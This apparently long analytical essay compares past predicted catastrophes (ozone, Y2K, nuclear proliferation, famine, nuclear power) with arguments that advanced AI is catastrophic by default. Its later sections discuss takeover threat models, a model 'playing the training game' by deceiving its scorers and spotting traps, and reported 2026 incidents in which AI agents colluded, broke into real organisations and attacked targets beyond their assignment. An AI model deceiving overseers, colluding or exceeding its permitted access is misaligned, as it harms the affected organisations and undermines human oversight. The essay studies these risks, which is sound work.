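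Counting only the treaty would understate the response. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) quotes a 2007 study that found the treaty delayed warming by 7–12 years. The study also found that the response to the 1974 warning, which included consumer boycotts and national laws, delayed warming by 13–18 years if CFC use would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, or by 31–45 years if it would have grown by 7%.

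Even with a milder baseline, this is the best-supported case of a technology that was leading to catastrophe by default. Millions of deaths meet the definition, though they would have been spread over many decades.

### The year 2000 computer fault

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer could treat 2000 as 1900. A pension office's software might calculate the age of a woman born in 1930 as minus thirty. By the late 1990s, some people expected this fault, known as Y2K, to bring down power grids and banks, and a few expected the end of civilisation.

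American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. When the year 2000 began, people reported hundreds of faults. Some American Medicare payments were late, a spy satellite worked badly for a while, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Staff corrected most faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

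Nobody modelled what would have happened without the Y2K repairs, but some countries had started late or spent little, and many experts had predicted trouble there. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that governments warned travellers away from Italy and Russia and withdrew embassy staff. The Senate committee expected several computer failures at a substantial share of Chinese companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. When a UN-sponsored centre predicted only limited trouble, an analyst quoted by Computerworld called the idea that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready "ridiculous". All these countries had few problems.

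Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) concludes that most Y2K spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The comparison between countries supports this conclusion, but less strongly than it first appears, because the countries that prepared little differed from the United States in other ways. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke.

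Countries that started their Y2K repairs late also benefited from work done elsewhere. They could use diagnostic tools and experience from countries that had started early, and multinational companies repaired their own systems wherever they operated. Some organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand. Spending figures can also mislead. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that the £1.6 million the Italian government was said to have spent covered only the running costs of a coordinating body.

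Tests on the equipment itself provide better evidence. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000. The forecast was at least 2,000 times too high for the part of the problem that most threatened power and water supplies.

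The Senate Special Committee still judged the spending necessary, because the testimony it heard in 1998 and early 1999 made the danger look real. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the spending. From the evidence, I think many organisations that made no repairs would have suffered weeks of expensive confusion over bills, wages and benefits, but that millions of deaths were very unlikely.

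### The spread of nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963, while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He feared that a president in the 1970s might have to face 15, 20 or 25 of them. People who retell this tend to leave out the condition "unless we are successful", which is in the transcript at The American Presidency Project.

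Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their weapons programmes.

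We mostly have to guess how the Cold War would have gone without those efforts. The political scientist Philipp Bleek has listed about thirty countries that at least explored getting the bomb, including Sweden, Switzerland and Australia. Some of them would have lost interest anyway, because a bomb is expensive and alarms neighbouring countries. Without those efforts, the number of nuclear-armed countries would therefore probably have been between nine and thirty. Kennedy's range falls well inside that, but nine to thirty is a wide range.

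Proliferation matters mainly because it could lead to nuclear war. Nine nuclear-armed countries make 36 pairs that could fight each other, and 25 would make 300. Few of those pairs are enemies, but the two superpowers came close to disaster several times even with plenty of money for safeguards.

On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and looked like a huge Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

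### The famines that Ehrlich expected

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, even if emergency programmes began immediately. Famines that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Cambodia, probably killed a few million people.

The usual explanation is the Green Revolution, the spread of wheat, rice and other crops that scientists had bred for much higher yields. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender tried to measure its effects in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021). New varieties of different crops reached farmers at different dates, so the researchers could compare crops that already had new varieties with crops that didn't. They then estimated how much each of 90 developing countries gained, based on the mix of crops it grew beforehand.

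The new varieties raised food crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If they had come ten years later, income per person across these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the delay would have cost the countries a total of $83 trillion by then, about a year of world output. If the varieties had never come, income per person might have been only half as high, though Gollin and colleagues stress how uncertain that figure is.

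They also found that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010, because families had fewer children as yields rose. This counts against the theory that extra food only feeds a larger population, which then goes hungry again.

These estimates don't measure famine deaths, so they don't show that the hundreds of millions of deaths Ehrlich predicted would have happened without the Green Revolution. With a third less food from the same land, prices would have risen and many poor people would have eaten less. But farmers would have cleared more land, and rich countries could have sent more grain.

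General worry about famine helped to produce the Green Revolution, which was a deliberate intervention. Aid agencies and the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations paid for it, partly because they feared hunger and revolution in Asia and Latin America. The new International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 crosses between rice varieties a year, whereas India's whole rice programme had been making a few dozen.

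That doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast. The institute opened in 1960, eight years before his book, so he should have taken its breeding programmes into account. He had also said that no new programme could prevent the famines, so he can't point to later action to explain why they didn't happen, as a forecaster who had written "unless we act" could.

### Nuclear power, where the response may have been the danger

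The other four cases concern what happens if people do too little. Critics of nuclear regulation say that people did too much.

In 1957, a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large nuclear reactor might kill 3,400 people. After accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, many governments made reactors harder to build. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023.

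Chernobyl was about as bad as the accident described in the 1957 study. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that its radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and other estimates are several times higher. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation.

Coal plants kill people even when they operate normally. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with well under one for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year. Replacing twenty reactors would cause about 4,000 deaths every year, as many as the UN agencies' estimate for Chernobyl.

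Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If restrictions kept the industry to half the size it would otherwise have reached, they caused roughly as many deaths, and the response to the predicted catastrophe was itself a catastrophe.

But American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction kept running over budget. The strict rules may also be one reason there have been so few bad accidents. The critics' case is strongest where a government closed reactors that were running safely. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closures after 2011 led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from burning more coal.

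This case shows why the test has to apply to interventions as well as technologies. A regulator who asks only how many people reactors might kill will always conclude that fewer reactors are safer.

### How a heeded warning comes to look like a false alarm

When a response prevents a disaster, people see only its cost. After Y2K, companies had repair bills and the power was still on. Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory. Sceptics said they had been right all along, and the people who had organised the repairs said the repairs had worked. Slate describes the people who had worried as slinking off in embarrassment, with little interest in finding out what had gone right.

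We can calculate how much to learn about a warning when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose the warning has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the disaster has a 90% chance of happening without a response and a 2% chance with one. If it is unsound, the disaster won't happen either way.

If nobody responds and nothing happens, the chance that the warning was sound falls to

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

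If people do respond and nothing happens, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%.

In the second case, the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the warning was a false alarm or that the response worked. The response may have prevented the catastrophe, or there may have been no danger in the first place.

When people have acted to prevent a predicted catastrophe, we can still check the prediction by looking for evidence that their response didn't erase. Scientists measured the ozone hole before the treaty had any effect, and engineers tested the chips. Someone checking a warning about wolves could look for tracks.

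In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 warnings that critics had called false alarms. They judged that regulators had acted against a nonexistent danger in only four cases. In most of the others, the danger was real, nobody knew yet whether it was, or regulators hadn't acted. Some of these verdicts are debatable, but people clearly use the label "false alarm" too freely.

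### What survivors can learn from surviving

There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%. At 2% a year, it would have been 21%. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high annual risk.

The record is even less useful for judging the risk of extinction, because only survivors can read it. Suppose technology has a 1% chance of wiping everyone out each century on 500 inhabited planets, and a 50% chance on another 500. After a century, about 495 of the safer planets and 250 of the dangerous ones would still have inhabitants. Historians on all 745 could correctly report that technology had never wiped out their population, but about a third of those planets would still face a 50% chance of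 extinction in the next century.

Someone who estimates the risk by counting their planet's past extinctions will get zero, whatever the real risk is. The historians could do a little better if they knew how the planets started out. The share of safe planets rises from half at the start to two thirds among the survivors, so surviving would be modest evidence of safety.

Some philosophers reject even that, because historians could never have observed their own extinction. John Leslie's example of a firing squad makes me doubt that objection. A prisoner whose fifty executioners all miss could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. On either view, a long record without catastrophe can't show that the risk is near zero, so the dispute matters less than it might seem.

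Events that leave witnesses are more informative. Researchers can count near misses, such as Petrov's, and smaller accidents with the same causes. They can also study the mechanism directly, as physicists did when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

### How selected cases mislead

People who argue that warnings are usually wrong cite Ehrlich and Y2K, but other cases support the opposite conclusion. In 1925 Alice Hamilton and other public health experts warned that leaded petrol would poison the public. Manufacturers sold it anyway, and the last country to stop selling it for cars, Algeria, did so in 2021. British factory inspectors were reporting on the dangers of asbestos in 1898, but Britain didn't ban it completely until 1999.

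The five cases here aren't a fair sample either. They are famous, usually because there was a dramatic forecast and a large response. Scares that nobody acted on, about products that turned out to be harmless, are mostly forgotten, and so are hazards that an engineer removed before anyone outside the factory heard about them.

The list of 88 alleged false alarms has the same limitation. It contains only warnings that somebody had already dismissed, so we can't use it to estimate how often warnings are right. A better study would first choose a set of warnings, such as all those issued by national science academies in a given decade, and then check what happened after each one.

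### What made the responses work, and what AI shares

The cases are more useful for learning how responses succeed than for estimating how often disasters happen. Four conditions helped, though no case fully met all four.

| | Visible harm or a direct test | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Ozone hole seen in 1985 | Yes, a few chemical companies | For sprays at first, later for most uses | 13 years from warning to treaty |
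| Y2K | Anyone could set a clock forward and watch | No, but owners gained from repairing their own systems | Corrected software | Several years, with a fixed deadline |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes, because bomb material is hard to make | An ally's protection, for some countries | Years for each new programme |
| Famine | Hunger in the 1960s | No, but a few institutes could breed the seed | Better seed | About a decade |

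Research on substitutes for CFCs grew after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, which is evidence against the common claim that the treaty succeeded because industry already had replacements. Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with those for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the number wasn't growing. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

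Patents on replacements rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, rather than all at once, which suggests that companies hadn't been hiding finished ones. Cheap pump sprays were already available for the early aerosol bans, but refrigeration needed years of research, which companies did once they expected the rules to last. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company couldn't escape the rules by moving. Responding to a predicted danger can therefore lead companies to develop substitutes, even though some responses depend on substitutes that already exist.

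A cheap substitute can also be worse than what it replaces. Coal made it easy to give up nuclear power.

AI has some of these features. Like CFCs and bomb material, the most capable models come from only a few producers, because the computing power needed to train them is so expensive. But Chinese developers are close behind American ones, and a copied model is much easier to move than a uranium plant.

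Some harm from AI is visible too, and OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The ozone hole, though, was an early stage of the damage scientists had predicted, and it grew slowly enough for governments to act. If an AI system hid its aims until nobody could stop it, there might be no such early stage, or people might see one and disagree about what it was, as they already do about the Hugging Face break-in.

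Superintelligence has substitutes for many uses. A hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need it. For a government that wants a decisive military advantage, a substitute is harder to think of, and in that case AI is more like nuclear weapons than like the CFCs in spray cans.

The comparison looks worst on timing. Governments took 13 years to get from Molina and Rowland's warning to the Montreal Protocol, and they were dealing with chemicals whose production might double in about 23 years. Nobody can be sure how many years remain before an AI company builds a system that people can't control. At the same pace, diplomats who started work in December 2026 would sign an AI treaty in 2039.

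## Weighing the argument that advanced AI is catastrophic by default

An AI treaty in 2039 would come too late only if AI leads to catastrophe before then. To judge whether it will, we have to look at how developers train AI systems and what those systems would then do, rather than at the history of refrigerators and rice.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives the broadest version of the argument. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) focuses on how ordinary training could produce an AI that seizes control. In another version, humans gradually lose influence without any AI seizing control.

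### MIRI's case, step by step

Bensinger and colleagues claim that AI will go far beyond human ability, that it will then pursue goals, that these will be the wrong goals, and that an AI with the wrong goals will destroy humanity. They add that governments could still prevent this outcome, and their estimate that it is more than 90% likely assumes that governments don't.

To support the claim about ability, they point out that AI has stayed at the human level only briefly in the fields it has mastered. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. They expect superintelligence to be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, with each doing about 200 years of thinking a week.

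Go is a favourable example because a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won. In chemistry or warfare, results come more slowly. MIRI's researchers accept that waiting for experiments would slow down a fast-thinking AI, but they expect it to manage with few experiments, as the designers of space probes do. The claim that AI won't stop at the human level is more plausible than the claim that it will far surpass that level within months.

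In the claim about goals, a system has a goal if it keeps acting to bring about a particular result whatever gets in the way, even if it has no feelings about the result. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, because it finds another attack if its opponent blocks the first. Companies want AI that can complete projects lasting months, and MIRI's researchers argue that no system could do this reliably without the same persistence.

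A system that persistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous because anyone who tries to switch it off or retrain it is an obstacle to that goal. Money, computers and influence also help with almost any goal, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

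A modern AI system could end up with the wrong goals because developers don't write its goals in directly. They choose a training method, which adjusts a huge number of internal settings until the system behaves well by some measure. The measure may be a poor one, which is a failure of *outer alignment*, or the system may end up with some other goal that happened to produce good scores, which is a failure of *inner alignment*.

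Bales and colleagues describe small examples of both. Developers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

MIRI uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and one result was a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI's researchers expect training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for what developers want, which will fail once a system is capable enough to have many new options.

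The comparison shows that such a failure is possible, but developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can examine a system, notice bad behaviour and retrain the system. MIRI's researchers give three reasons why this may not be enough. Nobody yet understands well how these systems work inside. Training a system not to show dangerous reasoning may only make the reasoning harder to detect. And good behaviour in tests, where an AI has no chance of taking over, doesn't show what it would do with a real opportunity. They call the first such opportunity the "first critical try", because if it goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.

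A bank has a similar problem with a cashier. It can watch her for years without finding out what she would do alone with the vault open. Banks hire cashiers anyway because they know a lot about people in general. MIRI's researchers think nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligent AI, and few people dispute this.

The claim that wrong goals would be lethal depends on an AI competing with people. People use land, energy and materials that an AI could put to other uses, and they might build a rival AI. Some economists' reasoning suggests that an AI would still gain by trading with people, since a stronger party can benefit from trade with a weaker one. MIRI's researchers reply that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. After that, horses' survival depended on how fond people were of them.

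### What ordinary training rewards

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of work, such as writing software and forecasting. People and automated tests score the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

She makes three assumptions:

- Magma races ahead and doesn't stop before its models could defeat humanity if they tried.
- This kind of training keeps working until Alex can do scientific research by itself.
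- Magma tries hard to make Alex behave well from day to day, but takes only simple and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the assumption about training plausible, but she adopts the other two only to find out what would happen without special precautions. She concludes that a takeover is then more likely than not, which is therefore a claim about a default path with an unusually clear baseline. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the same website, calls disaster likely by default under a similar condition, that today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody adds specific countermeasures.

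A model that can do AI research will recognize that it is in training and have a lot of information about the people who score it. Those people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each worth one point. An honest answer gets the point on 990 of them, but on the other ten the scorers believe something false and give the point for agreeing with them. A model that is always honest would score 990, while one that gives whatever answer the scorers will reward would score 1,000.

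If Magma hired better scorers, who got eight of those ten tasks right, the honest model's score would rise to 998, still below the other model's. The two models would tie only if the scorers made no mistakes, and even then training on those scores would not favour the honest one.

Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy *playing the training game*. It can still work when Magma takes obvious precautions. If Magma sets traps that tempt Alex to lie and then penalises the lies, Alex can score well by learning to recognise traps. Cotra expects such precautions to get rid of most everyday problems, such as prejudiced remarks or deleted files, so Alex would look safe enough to sell.

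Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research. They soon work too fast for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by crude signs such as rising profits. In the laboratory, Alex got the most reward by pleasing people, but now it could get more by taking control of the rewards and preventing anyone from taking it back. Cotra argues that Alex would probably try to seize power even if training had given it some other aim, because power would help with that too.

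If people stopped the first attempt, Magma would presumably penalise it. The penalty might make Alex give up such attempts or wait for a better chance.

The argument's weakest step is inferring what training will actually produce from what would earn the most reward. A student who studies history only for the grades may end up loving it. Similarly, a model might become honest early in training, when it isn't clever enough to fool anyone, and stay honest because the ten exceptions are so rare. Cotra doesn't find arguments of this kind convincing. She says it would be dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist yet fail to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward.

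She is right that nobody should stake much on that bet, but its danger doesn't show that it would lose. Experiments are needed to find out whether a 1% difference in reward makes a model deceptive, and whether the model then stays deceptive in new situations.

### Would the systems have dangerous goals?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in arguments like these and describes what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter. Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, doesn't claim that the gaps can't be filled.

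One gap in the argument is that the word "goal" covers very different systems. A thermostat has a goal of a sort. A better one might also open and close the windows. An extreme version would keep the room at 68 degrees by paying for research, changing the local culture and building a mining empire. That machine comes close to *utility maximisation*, which means always choosing whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. Instrumental convergence is most alarming for systems of this kind.

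Grace doubts that companies would want AI that is so strongly goal-directed. A supermarket chain would like an AI that improves its profits, but not one that takes every opportunity to do so, because any small mistake in describing what the chain wanted could be very expensive. Employers, too, often prefer people who reliably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in surprising ways. She adds that companies may still choose more goal-directed systems than would be good for society, since other people bear some of the harm.

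This is a strong reply to MIRI's inference that an AI able to carry out long projects will pursue its goals relentlessly. Many people spend years building a bridge and still stop when the client cancels it. But the reply concerns what companies would choose if they knew what they were getting, and MIRI and Cotra worry that training produces something nobody chose.

Grace also questions how bad slightly wrong goals would be. People's values differ, and we don't normally call it a catastrophe when somebody with different values influences the future. An AI's values therefore only have to be close enough to ours, and nobody knows how close that is.

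According to an older argument, human values are fragile, so leaving out just one could ruin the future. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, an AI might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that AI systems learn what human faces look like from enormous numbers of examples and, unlike a child drawing from memory, almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, someone listing human values might forget the dislike of boredom, but a system that learned them from examples would be much less likely to.

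An AI could know what people value without acting on it. MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligent AI to understand human ethics very well and still pursue something else. Grace acknowledges that if training can produce a system that only pretends to have the right values, its real values could be almost anything. Her argument about faces is therefore reassuring only if training doesn't produce such systems, and Cotra's story is weak on that same question.

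Two other replies concern the goals that AI will have. Grace notes that only long-term goals give a system much reason to gather resources. For example, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them won't spend the afternoon raising money for better lessons. Bales and colleagues report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that developers don't choose goals at random, so it doesn't matter what *most possible* goals would lead to.

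Goertzel's objection seriously weakens MIRI's comparison of possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Unlike a lottery, training favours some goals over others, so the argument needs to show that it favours dangerous ones. Grace's point about short-term goals probably won't hold up as long, because companies are deliberately training AI to do longer and longer tasks.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI with fully general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might give up a bad one. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their bad goals.

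More time to prepare would also improve the odds of getting the "first critical try" right. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay by Bensinger and colleagues guesses that a takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived. That would lower an estimate of 90% to 30%. If that guess is roughly right, the case for near-certain catastrophe depends heavily on how quickly superintelligence follows nearly human-level AI.

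### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it, a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* before criticising it. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make decisions. In culture, it produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, it runs an efficient state in which citizens no longer have a real part. Each change reinforces the others, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

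The cause is competition, as it was for the fishing captains. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies can also give less attention to its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

Better alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, and may speed it up, because an AI that does exactly what its owner intends will help the owner beat the competition. So even a good answer to Cotra's argument would leave the one from Kulveit and colleagues unanswered.

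Jedlička objects that society in these scenarios slides towards disaster without resisting, and that the feedback in them only makes things worse. Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike, partly over AI. The people AI displaces will often be highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

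He also expects people who make their living from AI to defend it, which could lead to serious conflict between "AI-loyalists" and their opponents. The European Union, China and the United States would take different paths because their institutions are so different. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations of a technological leap are powerful enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before the leap and might prevent it.

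This criticism is convincing when applied to a forecast, because a forecast of the next fifty years that includes no strikes, elections or riots is missing something. It is less convincing when applied to a claim about the default path, because a scenario can deliberately leave out resistance to show what would happen without it. Kulveit and colleagues would then have to say that they are leaving it out. According to Jedlička, they describe disempowerment as "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". It isn't clear whether a strike counts as part of that evolution or as an intervention.

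Resistance may also be weakest when people most need it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI can do all the work, a strike won't disrupt production. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that security forces enhanced by AI could contain a revolution. People would therefore have to resist early, while their labor is still needed, but at that stage AI may be making most of them better off.

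Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that a gradual loss of influence could go on for a long time before unrest broke out, and that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public was arguing about. He also concedes that a war over AI could itself be a catastrophe. He has shown that the smooth path is likely to be disrupted, but not that the disruption will lead to a better outcome.

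### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject treating AI like a new species, which they say both hopeful and fearful visions of the future tend to do. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but wouldn't have made clear that they were offering an alternative to seeing AI as exceptional.

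Their thesis has three parts. They describe present AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, that its effects will spread through the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They recommend treating AI as a tool and making society resilient to its failures.

A person can accept one part and reject another, for example by agreeing that the AI of 2025 was a tool but expecting the AI of 2035 to be something else. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the idea that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons.

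The prediction is also more modest than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the *median* outcome and give no probabilities. Even if catastrophe had a 20% chance, the median outcome could still be decades of slow, useful progress. Their prediction therefore conflicts with MIRI's 90% estimate, but someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance could accept nearly all of it.

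The prediction is harder to use against Cotra, who agrees that ordinary methods will solve the everyday problems and says this is why companies will trust a system they shouldn't. Even if AI tools worked well for decades, that wouldn't refute her unless some of them had been capable of a takeover. The slow spread of AI does help, though, because it gives people time to find faults before they depend on it everywhere.

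### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine the argument by asking how humanity might survive. They reduce the case for doom to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and they find two main ways each could fail.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
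|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never find out how to build extremely powerful AI | Millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans it | Each country or company gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | The AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | People and AI compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over thousands of years |

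"Destroy" here covers extinction, the loss of most of the population for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives. The results are for a period of a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with estimates for 2050.

An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for space, would be enough for the alignment story, even if it weren't benevolent. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that this wouldn't last, because a company whose AI left would build another that stayed and made money.

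They think a ban is most likely to follow an accident. A small accident probably wouldn't persuade anyone, though, and a very large one might kill everyone. A safety measure might save a city from an AI in 2030, so that nobody sees any need for a ban, and a more powerful AI might then destroy humanity in 2040. They conclude that preventing an accident can have a hidden downside, but not that people should let accidents happen.

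To estimate the probability of doom, they treat the stories as four layers of protection, all of which have to fail. If each layer fails half the time, the chance of doom is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or 6.25%. If each fails nine times in ten, it is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%. If each fails only one time in ten, it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The pessimist in this example thinks that each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, and ends up with a chance of doom that is 6,561 times as high.

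The method also shows how confident an optimist has to be. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI still arrives in 20% of cases. To keep the overall risk below 5%, alignment and oversight must succeed in more than three quarters of those cases.

Multiplying like this is easy to get wrong. Cappelen and colleagues define each figure as the chance that a layer fails *if the earlier layers have already failed*, so the multiplication is correct even if one layer's failure affects another's. A reader who instead estimates each layer separately and multiplies the results is assuming that the layers are independent, like four tosses of a coin.

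They probably aren't. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be an easy one, where each layer fails 20% of the time, or a hard one, where each fails 80% of the time. Averaged over both, every layer fails half the time, just as before. But the chance that all four fail is

0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.206,

or more than three times 6.25%. The failure of the first layer is a sign that we live in the hard world. The chance that the second fails is then 68% instead of 50%, and by the time three have failed, the fourth has a 79% chance of failing too.

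There are good reasons to expect such connections. Fierce competition makes a ban harder to agree on and leads companies to spend less time on alignment and oversight. An AI that can fool the people who train it can probably fool the people who monitor it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that the difficulties with alignment and oversight overlap. But the failure of one safeguard can also help another, since a ban becomes more likely if alignment fails early and visibly.

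The estimate also depends on which probabilities are multiplied. Listing ways to survive tends to make catastrophe look likely, because each one has to be defended, while listing everything that must happen before catastrophe makes it look less likely. For example, six steps that each have an 80% chance give a combined chance of only 26%. Joseph Carlsmith argued from a series of premises about catastrophe and, as Bales and colleagues report, put the risk at more than 10% by 2070. A careful estimator should try both methods and worry if the results are far apart.

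### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of these arguments date from before AI agents had done much in the real world. In 2026, agents from more than one developer attacked real systems without permission.

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated it with Redwood Research, and Cotra took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

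According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July, in which three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

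The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported both figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figures count completed attacks, so the rise could mean that the newer model was more inclined to overstep, or just better at attacking.

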